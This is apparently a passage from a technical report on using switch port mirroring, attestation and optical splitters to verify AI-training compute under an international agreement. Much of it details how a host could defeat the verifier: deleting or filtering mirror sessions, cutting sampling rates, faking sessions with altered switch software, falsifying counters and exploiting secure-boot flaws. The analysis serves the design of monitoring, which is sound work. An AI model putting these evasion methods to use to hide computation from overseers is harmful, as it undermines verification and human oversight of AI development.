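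nacicankaya's "tapswitch" would sample traffic inside the switch chip, after the receiver has turned the signal back into bits. The extra monitoring interface would need only a small amount of circuitry, comparable to what chip designers already include for testing, and would not delay the original traffic.

Existing chips have no such interface, and a software update can't add the wiring for one. NVSwitch is also proprietary, so only Nvidia could redesign it. nacicankaya expects it to take at least a year before manufacturing could start. After that, hosts would have to replace the switches in racks they already own.

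A modest monitoring interface could still be useful. If each of 72 accelerators sends one terabyte per second and all the switches in the rack share one 800-gigabit monitoring link, that link could carry about one packet in 720. This is more than enough to detect large gradient transfers, for which one packet in 1,024 is sufficient.

The verifier would also have to trust the chip. Under an agreement between the United States and China, an American company would be making the device that collects evidence for the Chinese side. nacicankaya proposes letting the host watch everything a tap sends to the verifier. This protects the host's secrets but doesn't show the verifier that the chip copied the traffic accurately. nacicankaya considers it an open question whether a tapswitch could be made trustworthy at a reasonable cost.

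The other option for copper is a retimer, a device inserted in the cable that reads the signal and sends out a clean version. Current models add about 60 nanoseconds per hop, which is substantial compared with the less than 90 added by an entire Quantum InfiniBand switch. They also don't give outsiders access to the data they recover, so this approach needs a retimer manufacturer's cooperation instead of Nvidia's.

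For now, the NVLink gap matters more for inference than for large training runs. A run on thousands of accelerators in NVL72 racks must still send gradients between racks, where the verifier has other ways to see them. That will change as the copper-connected groups grow. nacicankaya expects systems with 576 accelerators and recommends that verifiers rely more on the storage network and the connection to the outside world.

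### How many AI clusters use InfiniBand?

Most new AI clusters use Ethernet, a recent change. InfiniBand had more than 80 percent of the market in late 2023, when the research company Dell'Oro began tracking it, according to ISE Magazine's *Ethernet is Winning the War Against InfiniBand in AI Back-End Networks* (2025). In 2025, Ethernet accounted for more than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026).

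InfiniBand isn't disappearing, however. According to Digital IT News' *Dell'Oro Group Report*, InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 as Nvidia shipped 800-gigabit switches with its Blackwell Ultra accelerators, while Ethernet's share was again about two-thirds. Dell'Oro Group reports that Ethernet extended its lead in the second quarter.

On these figures, a verifier who relied on mirroring would miss somewhat less than a third of new AI fabrics by sales. The share of clusters in operation is probably higher, because many built when InfiniBand dominated must still be running. Sales are only a rough guide to computing capacity, since the two kinds of switch may differ in price.

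The gap is unlikely to be spread evenly among hosts. insideHPC's *AI Back-End Networks Continue Shift to Ethernet* (2025) lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI as the large buyers behind Ethernet's growth. So several of the companies most likely to train a frontier model are buying Ethernet switches, which can be mirrored, although some of them, including Meta, have also built large InfiniBand clusters.

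Ethernet may eventually be used for links inside racks as well. Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks* reports that Dell'Oro expected the first such uses in the second half of 2026, and Converge Digest reports that Dell'Oro forecasts Ethernet will become the dominant technology there too. If that happens, some traffic that now needs a tapswitch could pass through switches with ordinary mirroring, though they would have the same shortage of mirror destinations.

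If only Ethernet clusters were subject to mirroring, a host with something to hide would have a reason to buy InfiniBand. The parties to an agreement that relied on mirroring would need to require Ethernet in new clusters, persuade Nvidia to enable mirroring on InfiniBand, or provide for optical splitters on InfiniBand fiber.

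## What does the host control, and what could it change?

Even on an Ethernet fabric, where mirroring works, the host controls nearly everything between the original packet and the verifier's collector. Baker and colleagues want both parties to vet the monitoring devices, but with port mirroring the host's engineers install the switch, configure it, update its software and run the network that carries the copies to the collector.

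### From a setting to a copy

A copy reaches the collector only if all of these work: the session's settings, the switch's operating system, the driver that programs the chip, the chip's firmware, the startup process that checks this software, and the route to the collector.

The host's network administrators control the mirroring settings. In Cumulus Linux, these settings are in a short text file on the switch, and according to Nvidia, no sessions are configured by default. An administrator can delete every session with one command and apply the change with another, and can just as easily drop a source port or add a filter. The verifier can detect a deleted session because copies stop reaching the collector, but it can detect a missing source port only if it knows which accelerators should appear in the copies.

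The operating system reads those settings and passes them to the switch hardware. It also produces the status report that an administrator or inspector sees. The manufacturer usually supplies the operating system, but a host that uses SONiC can build its own version because the source code is public. A modified version could ignore part of the settings file and still display all of it. The mirrored copies would then differ from what the settings specify, but an inspector who logged in to the switch would see nothing wrong.

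The driver turns the settings into values the chip can use. The chip's maker typically writes the driver, and the host installs it with the operating system. If a modified driver gave the chip half the sampling probability the administrator had set, the operating system would still display the original value, but the collector would receive half as many copies. Without some other measurement, the verifier couldn't tell this from a drop in traffic.

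Firmware is harder for a host to change, since the manufacturer usually supplies it and the host only installs updates. Altered firmware could skip selected packets without leaving any sign in the operating system, and the collector would have little chance of detecting the omission. Programmable chips such as Intel's Tofino give the host more freedom, because it can write the program that selects packets for copying and could leave some out without changing the firmware.

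Secure boot is supposed to keep altered software off the switch. As the switch starts, each piece of software checks the digital signature on the next piece before running it. The manufacturer normally holds the signing keys, although the owner of a switch sold for use with any operating system may be able to choose which signatures it accepts. If secure boot fails, the host can replace the software in the other layers. The failure alone doesn't change the copies, so the collector wouldn't notice it. Even a perfect secure boot controls only which software runs, so an administrator can still delete a mirror session on genuine software.

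The last layer the host controls is the route to the collector. With ERSPAN, the switch looks up the collector's address in a routing table that the host maintains, then sends the copies to the next device on the route. If that device also belongs to the host, it could discard copies, change them or add invented ones, because ERSPAN has no authentication. The collector could detect missing copies from gaps in the Type II sequence numbers, unless the device renumbered the remaining copies.

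With basic SPAN, the mirrored traffic can travel over a single cable from the switch to the verifier's own collector. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors' cameras could confirm that nobody changes the limits on connections between chips. Cameras could watch this cable too, but they can't detect changes an administrator makes remotely in software.

### Removing, narrowing or faking a mirror

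An administrator can remove a mirror in about a minute. The collector then receives no traffic from the mirrored links, so the verifier knows when the copies stopped and which links they came from. If the accelerators on those links are still drawing full power, they are evidently running a workload.

Narrowing a mirror with a filter is harder to detect because copies keep arriving. Suppose a leaf switch connects 60 accelerators, of which 50 serve a declared chatbot and 10 work on an undeclared job. If a filter selects only packets from the chatbot's servers, the collector gets a complete record of the chatbot's traffic, and the other 10 accelerators appear idle. The ERSPAN sequence numbers have no gaps because the switch numbers only the copies it makes.

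Lowering the sampling rate makes every connection look smaller, though it doesn't hide any completely. Suppose the agreement requires the switch to copy one packet in 1,024 and the host sets it to one in 4,096. A verifier who still multiplies by 1,024 will estimate a 140-gigabyte gradient at 35 gigabytes. The verifier could detect the change from the RoCE packet sequence numbers, because sampled packets from one busy connection would be about 4,096 apart on average instead of 1,024. The verifier couldn't use them to detect a filter that removes the whole connection.

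Truncation is easier to spot than either, because the collector can compare each copy's length with the length in its IP header. A copy too short to include that header is obviously truncated.

A host could also fake a mirror by running switch software that reports a mirroring session it doesn't fully carry out. If the switch copied nothing, the collector would receive nothing, which would contradict the status report. The host would do better to copy only the traffic from declared work. The collector would then receive the same misleading record as with the filter, but an inspector who checked the switch's settings would find no filter.

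The host might also fill the gap in mirrored traffic with fake copies generated on a server. If the verifier collects only headers, the fakes need plausible addresses, sizes and timing. Whole packets are much harder to fake, because their contents have to match what the declared program produces when the verifier re-runs part of it. The host would probably have to perform most of the declared computation somewhere, since it couldn't predict which parts the verifier would check.

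Anyone with an administrator's password can remove or narrow a mirror, but faking one takes more skill. The host would need programmers who understood the switch's software and, on a switch with secure boot, a way around the signature checks.

### Innocent faults look the same

Mirrors often fail by accident, and Nvidia warns customers that mirrored traffic "is not guaranteed". A software upgrade stops the copying while the switch restarts. If the upgrade also resets the settings file, the mirroring sessions stay off until someone notices and restores them.

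Another monitoring feature can take the hardware that a mirror needs. If the verifier is using every mirror destination and an engineer turns on Nvidia's drop monitoring to investigate lost packets, the switch no longer has room for one of the mirrors. Routine work on packet filters can also disrupt mirroring. In Cumulus Linux, installing new filter rules with the wrong option removes the existing ones, which may include the rules that select packets for the verifier.

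In Cumulus Linux, a switch can't send ERSPAN copies unless it already has the Ethernet address of the next device on the route. A switch needs this address to send any packet and ordinarily requests it if it's missing, but ERSPAN copies don't trigger that request. Without the address, no copies are sent until an engineer fixes the problem, for example by sending a test message. This is probably most likely on a separate monitoring network, where there may be no other traffic to trigger the request.

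A broken link can also stop the copies even when another path exists. According to Nvidia, when two switches share a bundle of links and one loses its own link toward the collector, its copies can cross to the other switch only if the operator has changed a setting beforehand. Congestion is an even more common cause of missing copies, as the all-reduce example showed.

Each of these faults has a deliberate counterpart that looks much the same to the collector:

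| What the collector sees | Possible fault | Possible deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| No copies from one switch | Upgrade, broken link or missing Ethernet address | Deleted sessions or a changed route |
| No copies from some ports | Drop monitoring took a mirror destination | The host removed those ports from the session |
| No copies of some connections | An engineer left a troubleshooting filter in place | A filter that excludes an undeclared job |
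| Too few copies in busy periods | Congested mirror port | A slower mirror port, or a sampling rate that the host lowers in those periods |
| Headers without payloads | Truncation to save bandwidth | Truncation to hide the contents |

The host could therefore offer a plausible innocent explanation for almost any gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) discusses a similar problem for a device that records everything entering and leaving a data center. The host could fake hardware failures and time them to send a secret message. Real failures are common enough to hide the fake ones. Using figures from Meta's Llama 3 training, the paper estimates one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 96 a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs.

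In that design, a faked failure does little damage. It can cut off one of the model's replies at a chosen point, which conveys at most 13 bits, or about 1,000 bits a day at the normal failure rate. A faked mirror failure is far more serious because it hides all traffic on the affected links for as long as it lasts.

### Rules for gaps

An agreement that relied on mirroring would need rules for missing packet copies. Honest hosts would constantly be in breach if every missing copy counted as a violation, but if the verifier had to prove intent, a host could always blame a fault.

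One solution is to limit how long each switch may go without a working mirror, whatever the cause. Suppose each of the 128 leaf switches in the 8,192-accelerator network described earlier loses its mirror for one hour a month through ordinary faults. The verifier would see about four gaps a day but lose only 0.14 percent of the record. A limit of a few hours per switch per month would allow for these faults and still prevent the host from hiding a months-long training run in the gaps.

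The verifier should also look for patterns in the gaps. Innocent faults should have little to do with which job is running, so repeated gaps on the same few switches, or gaps that begin when a certain job does, would be suspicious even within the limit. Cankaya and colleagues similarly propose screening the record for suspicious failure rates. The agreement could require the host to give notice of planned upgrades, so that the verifier can tell the gaps they cause from unexpected ones.

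A stricter rule would require the host to stop the accelerators connected to a switch until its mirror worked again. The parties would then not need to argue about why the mirror failed. But if a training job spanned the whole cluster, stopping the 60 accelerators on one switch would make all the others wait. With 128 leaves and one hour-long fault per leaf per month, the job could be stopped for more than four hours a day. A host with spare servers could reduce the lost time by restarting the job without the affected ones. Even so, hosts would probably insist on a grace period for repairs.

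### Altered routers and failures of secure boot

There is public evidence that capable states secretly alter network equipment. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an August advisory from agencies in 13 countries, describes Chinese state-sponsored groups that broke into routers, changed their routes and turned on SPAN or ERSPAN to copy traffic. To hide their activity, the groups also cleared logs and sometimes restored or changed the stored settings. According to CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, the advisory draws on investigations in several countries through July 2025.

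A later advisory, NSA's *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026), reports that Russian intelligence operatives still exploit poorly configured routers. It mostly describes them copying the routers' settings, so it is better evidence that they can access routers than that they alter them.

Secure boot has failed too. CERT/CC's *Cisco Trust Anchor module (TAm) improperly checks code* (2019) describes a flaw that let someone logged in to a Cisco device bypass secure boot and make lasting changes to the hardware it relies on. CERT-EU's *Thrangrycat* (2019) reports that the flaw affected most Cisco devices. According to Tenable's *Thrangrycat*, however, Cisco publicly disputed that the flaw affected the Trust Anchor module.

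A more recent flaw affects data-center switches directly. According to a Cisco advisory, insecure startup settings on its Nexus switches let someone load software without a valid signature. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-20397* (2024) dates the flaw's publication to December 2024, and SecurityWeek's *Bootloader Vulnerability Impacts Over 100 Cisco Switches* puts the number of affected models at over 100. Cisco has released fixes for nearly all of them and knew of no malicious use. However, it warns that a switch can run a corrected version of the operating system and still have the vulnerable startup code, so a verifier would have to check both.

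An attacker needs either administrator credentials or physical access to the switch to exploit the Nexus flaw. That requirement substantially protects an ordinary customer, and INCIBE lists the flaw as medium severity, but a treaty host already has both the credentials and physical access.

None of these cases involved a faked mirror. The intruders in the August 2025 advisory turned mirroring on because they wanted the copied traffic. Still, the advisory shows that a settings file that looks correct today is weak evidence of what the switch was doing last week.

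### Could a large change stay secret?

To hide a violation large enough to matter, the host would have to alter many switches, even though altering one might be easy. If the undeclared job used 3,000 accelerators, with 60 on each leaf switch, the host would have to alter the mirrors on 50 leaf switches, and the changes would have to work for months. If even one of those mirrors still worked correctly, its copies would contain the job's traffic and the addresses of accelerators on other leaves. nacicankaya similarly argues that a host attacking network taps has to succeed in "every single attempt".

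If each altered leaf has an independent 1 percent chance per month of exposing the change, the chance that at least one of the 50 does so within six months is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. But the chances may not be independent. Large operators manage their switches centrally, so a single change to a shared template or software image could alter all 50. If the only risk were a 1 percent chance per month that someone discovered that one change, the total over six months would be about 6 percent. Having more switches therefore helps the verifier only if each one adds a separate opportunity for discovery.

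Individual switches do provide some chances to discover hidden traffic. When a switch fails, a technician may install a replacement with the standard settings, which will start copying the hidden traffic. An engineer investigating a fault may compare what a switch is doing with what its settings require. The host could prepare for these events, but each precaution is likely to involve telling more people about the hidden traffic.

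A host that alters its switches also risks discovery by its own security staff. The NSA advises operators to compare the settings on every device with the authorized version, check software against the manufacturer's records, and raise an alert when anyone creates a mirror session. A host that follows this advice already has people and automated tools looking for unexplained changes. It would have to tell the security team about the altered switches or exempt those switches from the checks, and either could arouse suspicion.

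To deceive the verifier, the host may have to do more than change the mirrors. nacicankaya points out that the host must get instructions into the cluster and results out, and must get any undeclared model past monitors on the storage network. If the verifier has its own devices at those points, altering the switches on the AI fabric won't defeat them.

How much protection the staff provide depends on the host. At a private company, an engineer who discovered the change could resign and talk to a journalist or the verifier. If the host is a state, it can restrict the work to a few people with security clearances and threaten them with prison.

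## Which checks would reveal a missing or altered mirror?

A verifier can't count on an insider to report an altered mirror, so it needs its own checks. Checking the switch's software helps against a faked mirror, and checking its settings helps against a removed or narrowed one. Comparing the mirrored copies with an independent measurement can reveal all three.

### How a switch reports its software

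Secure boot stops a switch from starting altered software, but it doesn't show an outsider what the switch started. *Measured boot* records a hash of each piece of software as the switch starts. In remote *attestation*, a security chip signs this record and the switch sends it to the verifier. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 9683, describes the procedure for routers and switches.

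The security chip is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which has between 8 and 24 registers for these hashes. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only "extend" the register, using a hash function H:

new value = H(old value, measurement)

The measurement is the hash of the next piece of software. The startup firmware measures the bootloader before running it, the bootloader measures the kernel (the core of the operating system), and so on. If the host has altered the kernel, the bootloader records a different measurement. The altered kernel can't restore the expected value, because that would require finding an input that produces a particular hash.

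The verifier then checks the record in four steps:

1. The verifier sends the switch a random number.
2. The TPM signs the register values together with that number, using a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The switch returns the signed values and a log of the individual measurements.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, recalculates the register values from the log, and compares the log with the hashes of genuine software.

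The random number prevents the host from replaying an old report. The key's certificate contains the switch's serial number, so the host can't answer with a report from an unaltered switch in another rack.

A valid report shows which software the switch started with. If the host had installed a modified operating system that displays a mirror session without carrying it out, the hash would be wrong. But the report reveals little about changes made after startup. Suppose a switch starts in January and the host uses a security flaw in March to alter a program in the switch's memory. A report from April would still match. Linux can also measure each program when it launches, but Fedorkow and colleagues do not cover continuous checks of running programs. The verifier could ask for restarts at random times, which would force the host to break in again after each one, but every restart would interrupt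 the host's work.

Fedorkow and colleagues wrote for owners who want to check their own equipment, but under a treaty the owner is the suspect. They note that measured boot can't check the code that makes the first measurement, so something else, such as firmware that nobody can change, has to guarantee that this code is genuine. They also ask the owner to protect the switch physically, because moving a TPM from a genuine switch into a counterfeit one may make the counterfeit's reports look authentic. A dishonest host could exploit either weakness because the switch is in its own building.

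The verifier must also decide whose certificates to accept. Ecosyste.ms' *TPM Enrollment and Attestation of Networking Devices for Device Owners* describes a workflow that checks a switch's built-in identity and then gives the switch certificates from its owner. Those certificates alone wouldn't satisfy a treaty verifier, since the host, as the owner, could issue one to a program that imitates a TPM. The verifier would need the manufacturer's certificates, or it could inspect each switch and install its own keys before the host puts the switch into service.

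### What current switches support

On Cisco's Nexus 9000 switches, a security chip called the Trust Anchor module starts the chain of signature checks. Cisco says the chain extends to the operating system, its kernel modules and the software that drives the switch chip. That would cover an altered driver that secretly halves the sampling rate. At each startup, the switch also compares the identity numbers of its main chips with a list that Cisco recorded at the factory, and stops if they don't match. Not every model has all these features. The switch is also mostly checking itself, so a verifier would still need a signed report of the results.

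Arista supports measured boot and signed TPM reports. In April 2026 it also documented two services, Enrollz and Attestz, that register a switch's security chip and check its measurements over the network. Arista acknowledges that the write protection on its startup firmware doesn't stop someone from physically reprogramming the memory chip that holds the firmware, tampering through privileged access to the serial console, or exploiting an undiscovered flaw in the upgrade process. A host has physical access and can give itself console access.

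Nvidia's most thorough attestation is on the NVLink switch in its GB200 system, which can't mirror traffic. According to Nvidia, separate security chips in that switch report on the firmware of several components, including the NVSwitch chip itself. A verifier would want the same from an Ethernet switch, to detect altered chip firmware.

For Ethernet, Nvidia lists secure boot on a Spectrum-4 switch that runs Cumulus Linux. Support for remote attestation is less certain, because Nvidia marks the command that uploads the TPM's measurement log as "pruned on CL", which probably means Cumulus Linux doesn't have it.

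Even where Nvidia's switches report measurements, the coverage has gaps. For NVOS, the operating system of the newest InfiniBand switches, Nvidia documents measurements of the firmware, bootloaders, kernel and secure boot policy. The list omits programs that start after the kernel, which would include those that handle settings. Nvidia (2025) supplies reference hashes for the firmware and secure boot policy, but a verifier would have to calculate the hashes for the bootloaders and kernel from a copy of the software that it trusts.

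SONiC is only an operating system, so attestation on a SONiC switch depends on the switch's hardware, including whether the manufacturer fitted a TPM. Because SONiC's source code is public, the two parties could agree on a version, and the verifier could compile it and calculate the expected hashes without relying on a manufacturer. This works only if both parties' compilers produce identical files.

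With the other systems, the verifier has to trust the manufacturer. Cisco programs the identity of its Hyperfabric switches into the security chip during a closed manufacturing process, and Nvidia's certificates lead back to an authority that Nvidia runs. A Chinese verifier in an American data center would therefore depend on American companies. If the US government persuaded or forced one of them to sign altered firmware, the firmware would still pass attestation. An American verifier would have the same problem with Chinese switches.

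### Reporting and approving changes to settings

A switch with genuine software can still have a mirror session that leaves out ten accelerators. To catch this, the verifier needs to see the session's settings, and the simplest way is for the switch to send them automatically. The switch should report the source ports, filters, truncation length, sampling rate and route to the collector. It should also report the values the switch chip is using, in case the driver has changed the settings.

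The switch should send a report whenever a setting changes. If the verifier only read the settings every hour on the hour, the host could mirror less traffic for 59 minutes and restore the settings before the next reading.

A host has good reason not to export all its settings, since foreign intelligence services already try to steal router settings. The host could send the mirroring settings in readable form and only a hash of the rest. If the hash changed, the verifier would know that something else had changed and could ask for an explanation.

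The TPM could make the history of changes harder to erase. Fedorkow and colleagues suggest that designers may want to keep rare, important events, such as configuration changes, separate from routine measurements. A manufacturer could reserve one register for changes to mirroring. Software can only extend a register, so a host that narrowed a mirror and later restored it would leave a trace until a restart cleared the register. The restart would also interrupt the copies, which the verifier would notice. This works only if the operating system records each change accurately, which is one reason to combine it with attestation.

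Under a stronger rule, the switch would reject any change to its mirroring settings unless both parties had signed it. Cisco's Nexus 9000 switches have a related feature called a consent token, which gives someone temporary low-level access to the switch only with the customer's consent. Requiring two signatures would probably take new software, which would also have to block low-level access, because an administrator with full control of the operating system could bypass the rule.

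Joint approval would also give a foreign government a veto over part of the host's network maintenance. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification mechanisms that also serve as enforcement tools, and this veto could become such a tool. The parties could limit the veto to the mirroring settings and let the host make emergency repairs without approval. Any copies lost during those repairs would count toward the host's allowance for gaps.

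Neither reports nor approvals cover the cables. If the host moves ten accelerators from a mirrored switch to one the verifier doesn't know about, every setting on the mirrored switch stays the same. The verifier needs an accurate map of the cabling, which inspectors have to check in person.

### Comparing copies with counters

Port counters, which help measure accidental loss, can also help reveal a filter. On the leaf switch with 50 accelerators serving a chatbot and 10 running an undeclared job, suppose each of those 10 sends 20 gigabytes every 2 seconds. Their ports together receive 360 terabytes per hour. A filter keeps this traffic out of the mirrored copies, but the switch's port counters still include it.

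The host can falsify those counters, so the verifier should also read the counters at the other end of each link, on the servers' network cards. Traffic to other leaves also crosses the spine switches, which have their own counters. To keep the totals consistent, the host would have to falsify the counters on the leaves, the servers and dozens of spines by matching amounts. A host that manages all these devices centrally may need only a few changes to shared software to do this. The check becomes much stronger if the verifier supplies some of the network cards, because the host then can't easily change the readings at one end of those links.

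The comparison has to allow for small discrepancies, including those caused by dropped packets and pause frames. The verifier should use the original packet lengths, since ERSPAN headers and truncation change the size of the copies. With a tolerance of 1 percent, a host could hide a job that exchanged a hundredth as much data as the declared work on the same links. Most large training runs would be far too slow under that limit.

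A verifier can compare the mirrored traffic with power meter readings, which don't come from the network. Baker and colleagues propose sensors that estimate how much computing a data center does, so the verifier can check whether the declared work adds up to the total. If ten accelerators appear idle in the mirrored traffic but draw as much power as their neighbors, the mirror is probably incomplete.

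### Sending test packets

The verifier can also send numbered packets through a mirrored port and count the copies that reach the collector. This tests everything from the session's settings to the route and would quickly reveal many accidental faults, such as a missing Ethernet address for the next device on the route.

Test packets can also reveal a changed sampling rate. If the agreement requires the switch to copy one packet in 1,024 at random, a million test packets should produce 977 copies, give or take 60. If the host has changed the rate to one in 4,096, only about 244 will arrive.

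Test packets sent at random moments can understate how much training traffic the mirror misses. In the earlier example of an overloaded mirror, the training burst took up a fifth of each step, and the switch lost three-quarters of the copies during the burst. Random test packets would show an average loss of only 15 percent. The verifier would have to calculate the loss separately for busy and quiet periods to discover that it was missing most of the training traffic.

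Test packets are much less effective against a dishonest host. If a filter excludes the ten undeclared accelerators by address, packets from the verifier's own server will pass the test every time. The verifier could instead choose two accelerators at random and ask the host to send data between them, but the request would warn the host, and a script could remove the filter before sending the data. The test would then show only that the mirror was working during the test.

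### Optical splitters on random links

To check the mirror without warning the host, the verifier needs a second record of ordinary traffic that the host can't connect to a particular check. An optical splitter can provide one. The verifier uses it to record a link's traffic for a short time, then looks for the same packets in the mirrored copies already at its collector. Zhang and Moore made the same comparison on a 1-gigabit link to measure a mirror's accuracy. In a treaty check, a connection that appears in the splitter's record but never in the mirror's would suggest that a filter is removing it from the mirror.

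Ten seconds would be enough to record five 2-second training steps. At 20 gigabytes per step, that is only 100 gigabytes in each direction.

If the host has altered the mirrors on a fraction p of the links and the verifier makes k random checks, the chance of choosing at least one altered link is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 5 percent of links are altered, 60 random checks would find at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. The formula doesn't depend on the total number of links. Cankaya and colleagues use it for checks on a host's records, where 3,200 random checks would find misreporting of 0.1 percent with a probability of 96 percent.

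The table applies the formula to the earlier cluster with 7,680 accelerators, each on its own link.

| Altered links | Share of all links | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 39% | 7 | 10 |
| 384 | 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 77 | 1% | 299 | 459 |

Hiding a job on 3,000 accelerators would be very risky for the host, since ten checks would almost certainly find it. Even in the 5 percent case, a verifier that checked one link an hour would finish the 60 checks in two and a half days.

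These figures assume that the host can't foresee a check or react to it. If the host knew about half of the 60 checks in advance and restored the mirrors for those, only the other 30 could catch it, and the chance of detection would fall to 79 percent. The chance would be zero if the host did this for all 60.

Connecting a splitter to a link interrupts the traffic, so if inspectors waited until a check to fit one, the host could fix the mirror first. They would have to install splitters on many links in advance and choose later which ones to read. A splitter diverts light whether or not anything is recording it, so the host's equipment can't tell which links the verifier has chosen. The recorders would have to be in a closed room or cabinet so that the host's staff couldn't see the choice either. nacicankaya discusses optical circuit switches, which redirect light from one fiber to another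 and could let one recorder serve many splitters. Finding cheaper ways to sample at scale remains an open research question.

The links also have to be chosen at random by a method both parties accept, because the host may worry that the verifier will target its most secret work. Cankaya and colleagues describe a coin-flip protocol in which each party commits to a number before either reveals it, and the result depends on both. The parties could adapt it so that the verifier commits to a secret number, the host announces its own, and the two numbers together determine which link is checked. The verifier would reveal its number only after the check, so the host couldn't predict the choice but could confirm afterward that the verifier hadn't picked the link to spy on a particular project.

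The formula makes further assumptions that may not hold:

- *Every link is on the verifier's list.* A random choice can never select a cable that inspectors don't know about.
- *The hidden traffic is flowing during the check.* If the undeclared job runs only half the time, 60 checks on the 5 percent case have a 78 percent chance of success, and the verifier needs 119 to get back to 95 percent.
- *The link uses optical fiber.* Splitters don't work on the short copper cables that join some servers to their switches.
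- *The verifier recognizes an altered mirror when it finds one.* On a heavily overloaded mirror, ordinary losses could hide a deliberate omission.

An honest host will sometimes fail a check too. If each switch's mirror is down for one hour a month, the chance that at least one of 60 checks falls during an outage is about 8 percent. A single mismatch should lead to more checks on the same switch before anyone accuses the host.

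### Who should supply the switches?

The verifier could avoid many of these checks by supplying the switches itself. It would know what software they ran, and it alone would hold the administrator passwords. But the host's most valuable network would then send its traffic through a foreign government's equipment.

The host would mainly fear spying, because the switches would carry gradients and other data it wants to protect, and a dishonest switch could send some of that data out among the mirrored copies. The host would also worry about breakdowns, because it couldn't easily tell an accident from sabotage.

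nacicankaya proposes several protections for a host that has to accept a verifier's network taps. The host could insist on published designs, take sample devices apart, keep the verifier's hardware physically separate from its own, and limit how much data may leave. Watching everything a tap sends, another of nacicankaya's measures, would suit a mirror well, because the host could fit a passive splitter to the cable between the switch and the collector. Physical separation is impossible for a switch that carries the host's own traffic.

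Dismantling a random sample of switches gives the host limited protection against tampering by the verifier. Suppose the verifier delivers 150 switches and the host takes 15 apart. If the verifier has tampered with 15 of the 150, the host has about an 80 percent chance of finding at least one. If the verifier has tampered with only one, the chance is 10 percent, and one may be enough to steal valuable data. Sampling works better when the verifier inspects a host's switches, because a host hiding a large training run has to alter dozens of them.

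As a compromise, the host could buy ordinary switches and let the verifier seal them. Both parties could choose the units at random from the manufacturer's stock, so nobody at the factory would know which ones were going to a monitored data center. Tamper-evident enclosures and cameras, which nacicankaya suggests for taps, would make it hard to reprogram the startup firmware, swap the TPM or connect to the serial console unnoticed. The seals would have to leave the fans, power supplies and optical modules accessible for repairs. They wouldn't stop an administrator from changing settings over the network, so the verifier would still need reports of those changes.

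### Can the parties trust the chips?

Attestation depends on the security chip, and the accuracy of the copies depends on the switch chip. A government might tamper with either before the switch leaves the factory. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to verify chips from design through production and finds that none gives sufficient protection by itself. Cankaya and colleagues cite the survey and apply its conclusion to highly capable adversaries, which would include the states in a treaty.

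Baker and colleagues mention three kinds of attack. A supplier could hide a malicious circuit in a design block that the chip's maker buys. A factory could change the chemical treatment (doping) of a few transistors without changing the circuit's layout. Or someone could replace the silicon inside a genuine package. A software update can't repair any of these after installation. They also list as an open problem the more basic task of checking whether a scan of a chip matches its design files.

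Ilhan and colleagues recommend that neutral organizations carry out several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose failure would do the most damage. In a mirrored network, those chips would presumably include the security chip and the switch chip. Rival states would first have to agree on which organizations were neutral, and manufacturers would have to open up production processes that they normally keep secret.

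Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem with a system that doesn't need any processor to be trusted by both parties. Each party uses its own processors and watches the other's through passive splitters. Random splitter checks on a mirror have the same advantage. If a hidden circuit in the switch chip skipped certain packets, the verifier's own recorder would still capture them on the links the verifier had chosen. By contrast, a flaw in the security chip could make every attestation report worthless without any outward sign. The verifier should therefore rely more on spot checks than on attestation when dealing with a state that can tamper with chips.

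## Where would mirroring serve better than an optical splitter?

A verifier that needs optical splitters to check the mirrors could consider fitting splitters everywhere instead of mirrors. On most fiber links this would give better evidence, because the host would have to tamper with a sealed part to falsify a splitter's output, and the diverted light carries every packet, including the pause frames that mirrors miss. Stock exchanges already record traffic this way. nacicankaya notes that the German exchange uses dozens of network taps, in an industry where regulators demand complete, timestamped records from traders who may want to hide what they did.

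Mirroring is more useful where a splitter can't work, where the verifier can't wait for new hardware, or where the host won't let whole packets leave its equipment.

| | Port mirroring | Optical splitter |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Ethernet switch ports, on copper or fiber | Fiber links with enough spare light |
| Completeness | The switch discards copies when a mirror port is overloaded | The light carries every packet, but a slow recorder can lose some |
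| Integrity | Depends on the host's switch | Depends on a passive part that the verifier can seal |
| Cost | Small for samples, high for whole copies | About 0.2 to 1.5 percent of data center cost on the AI fabric |
| Installation | A few commands if ports and collectors are available | Work on every link, and possibly years of manufacturing |
| Disruption | None to the links, though copies can congest the switch | A short interruption, then a weaker signal |
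| Host's secrets | The host can cut off payloads inside the switch | The verifier's recorder receives everything |

### Does the link have enough light?

A splitter that diverts 10 percent of the light weakens the original signal by −10 · log₁₀(0.9), or about 0.46 decibels. Imperfections and splices can raise this to about 0.76. A common type of 400-gigabit link tolerates about 3 decibels of loss in total, and four connectors account for 1.4 of that.

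nacicankaya concludes that splitters diverting 5 or 10 percent are feasible on single-mode fiber, which hosts typically use for longer links. Multimode fiber, a cheaper kind for short distances, has less light to spare. There, a 5 percent splitter works only if the cable runs directly between two devices, without the usual patch panels. Even on single-mode fiber, some links in a large cluster are already weak. Citing measurements from Meta's data centers, nacicankaya expects an extra loss of half a decibel to cause measurably more failures across a large number of links, and a brief failure on one link can disrupt a whole training job.

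The diverted light must also be strong enough to read. A 10 percent splitter typically sends the recorder 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts per lane. For the faster signals in upcoming 1.6-terabit links, the best receiver nacicankaya found needs about 0.33 milliwatts, so the recorder would need an amplifier or a more sensitive kind of detector.

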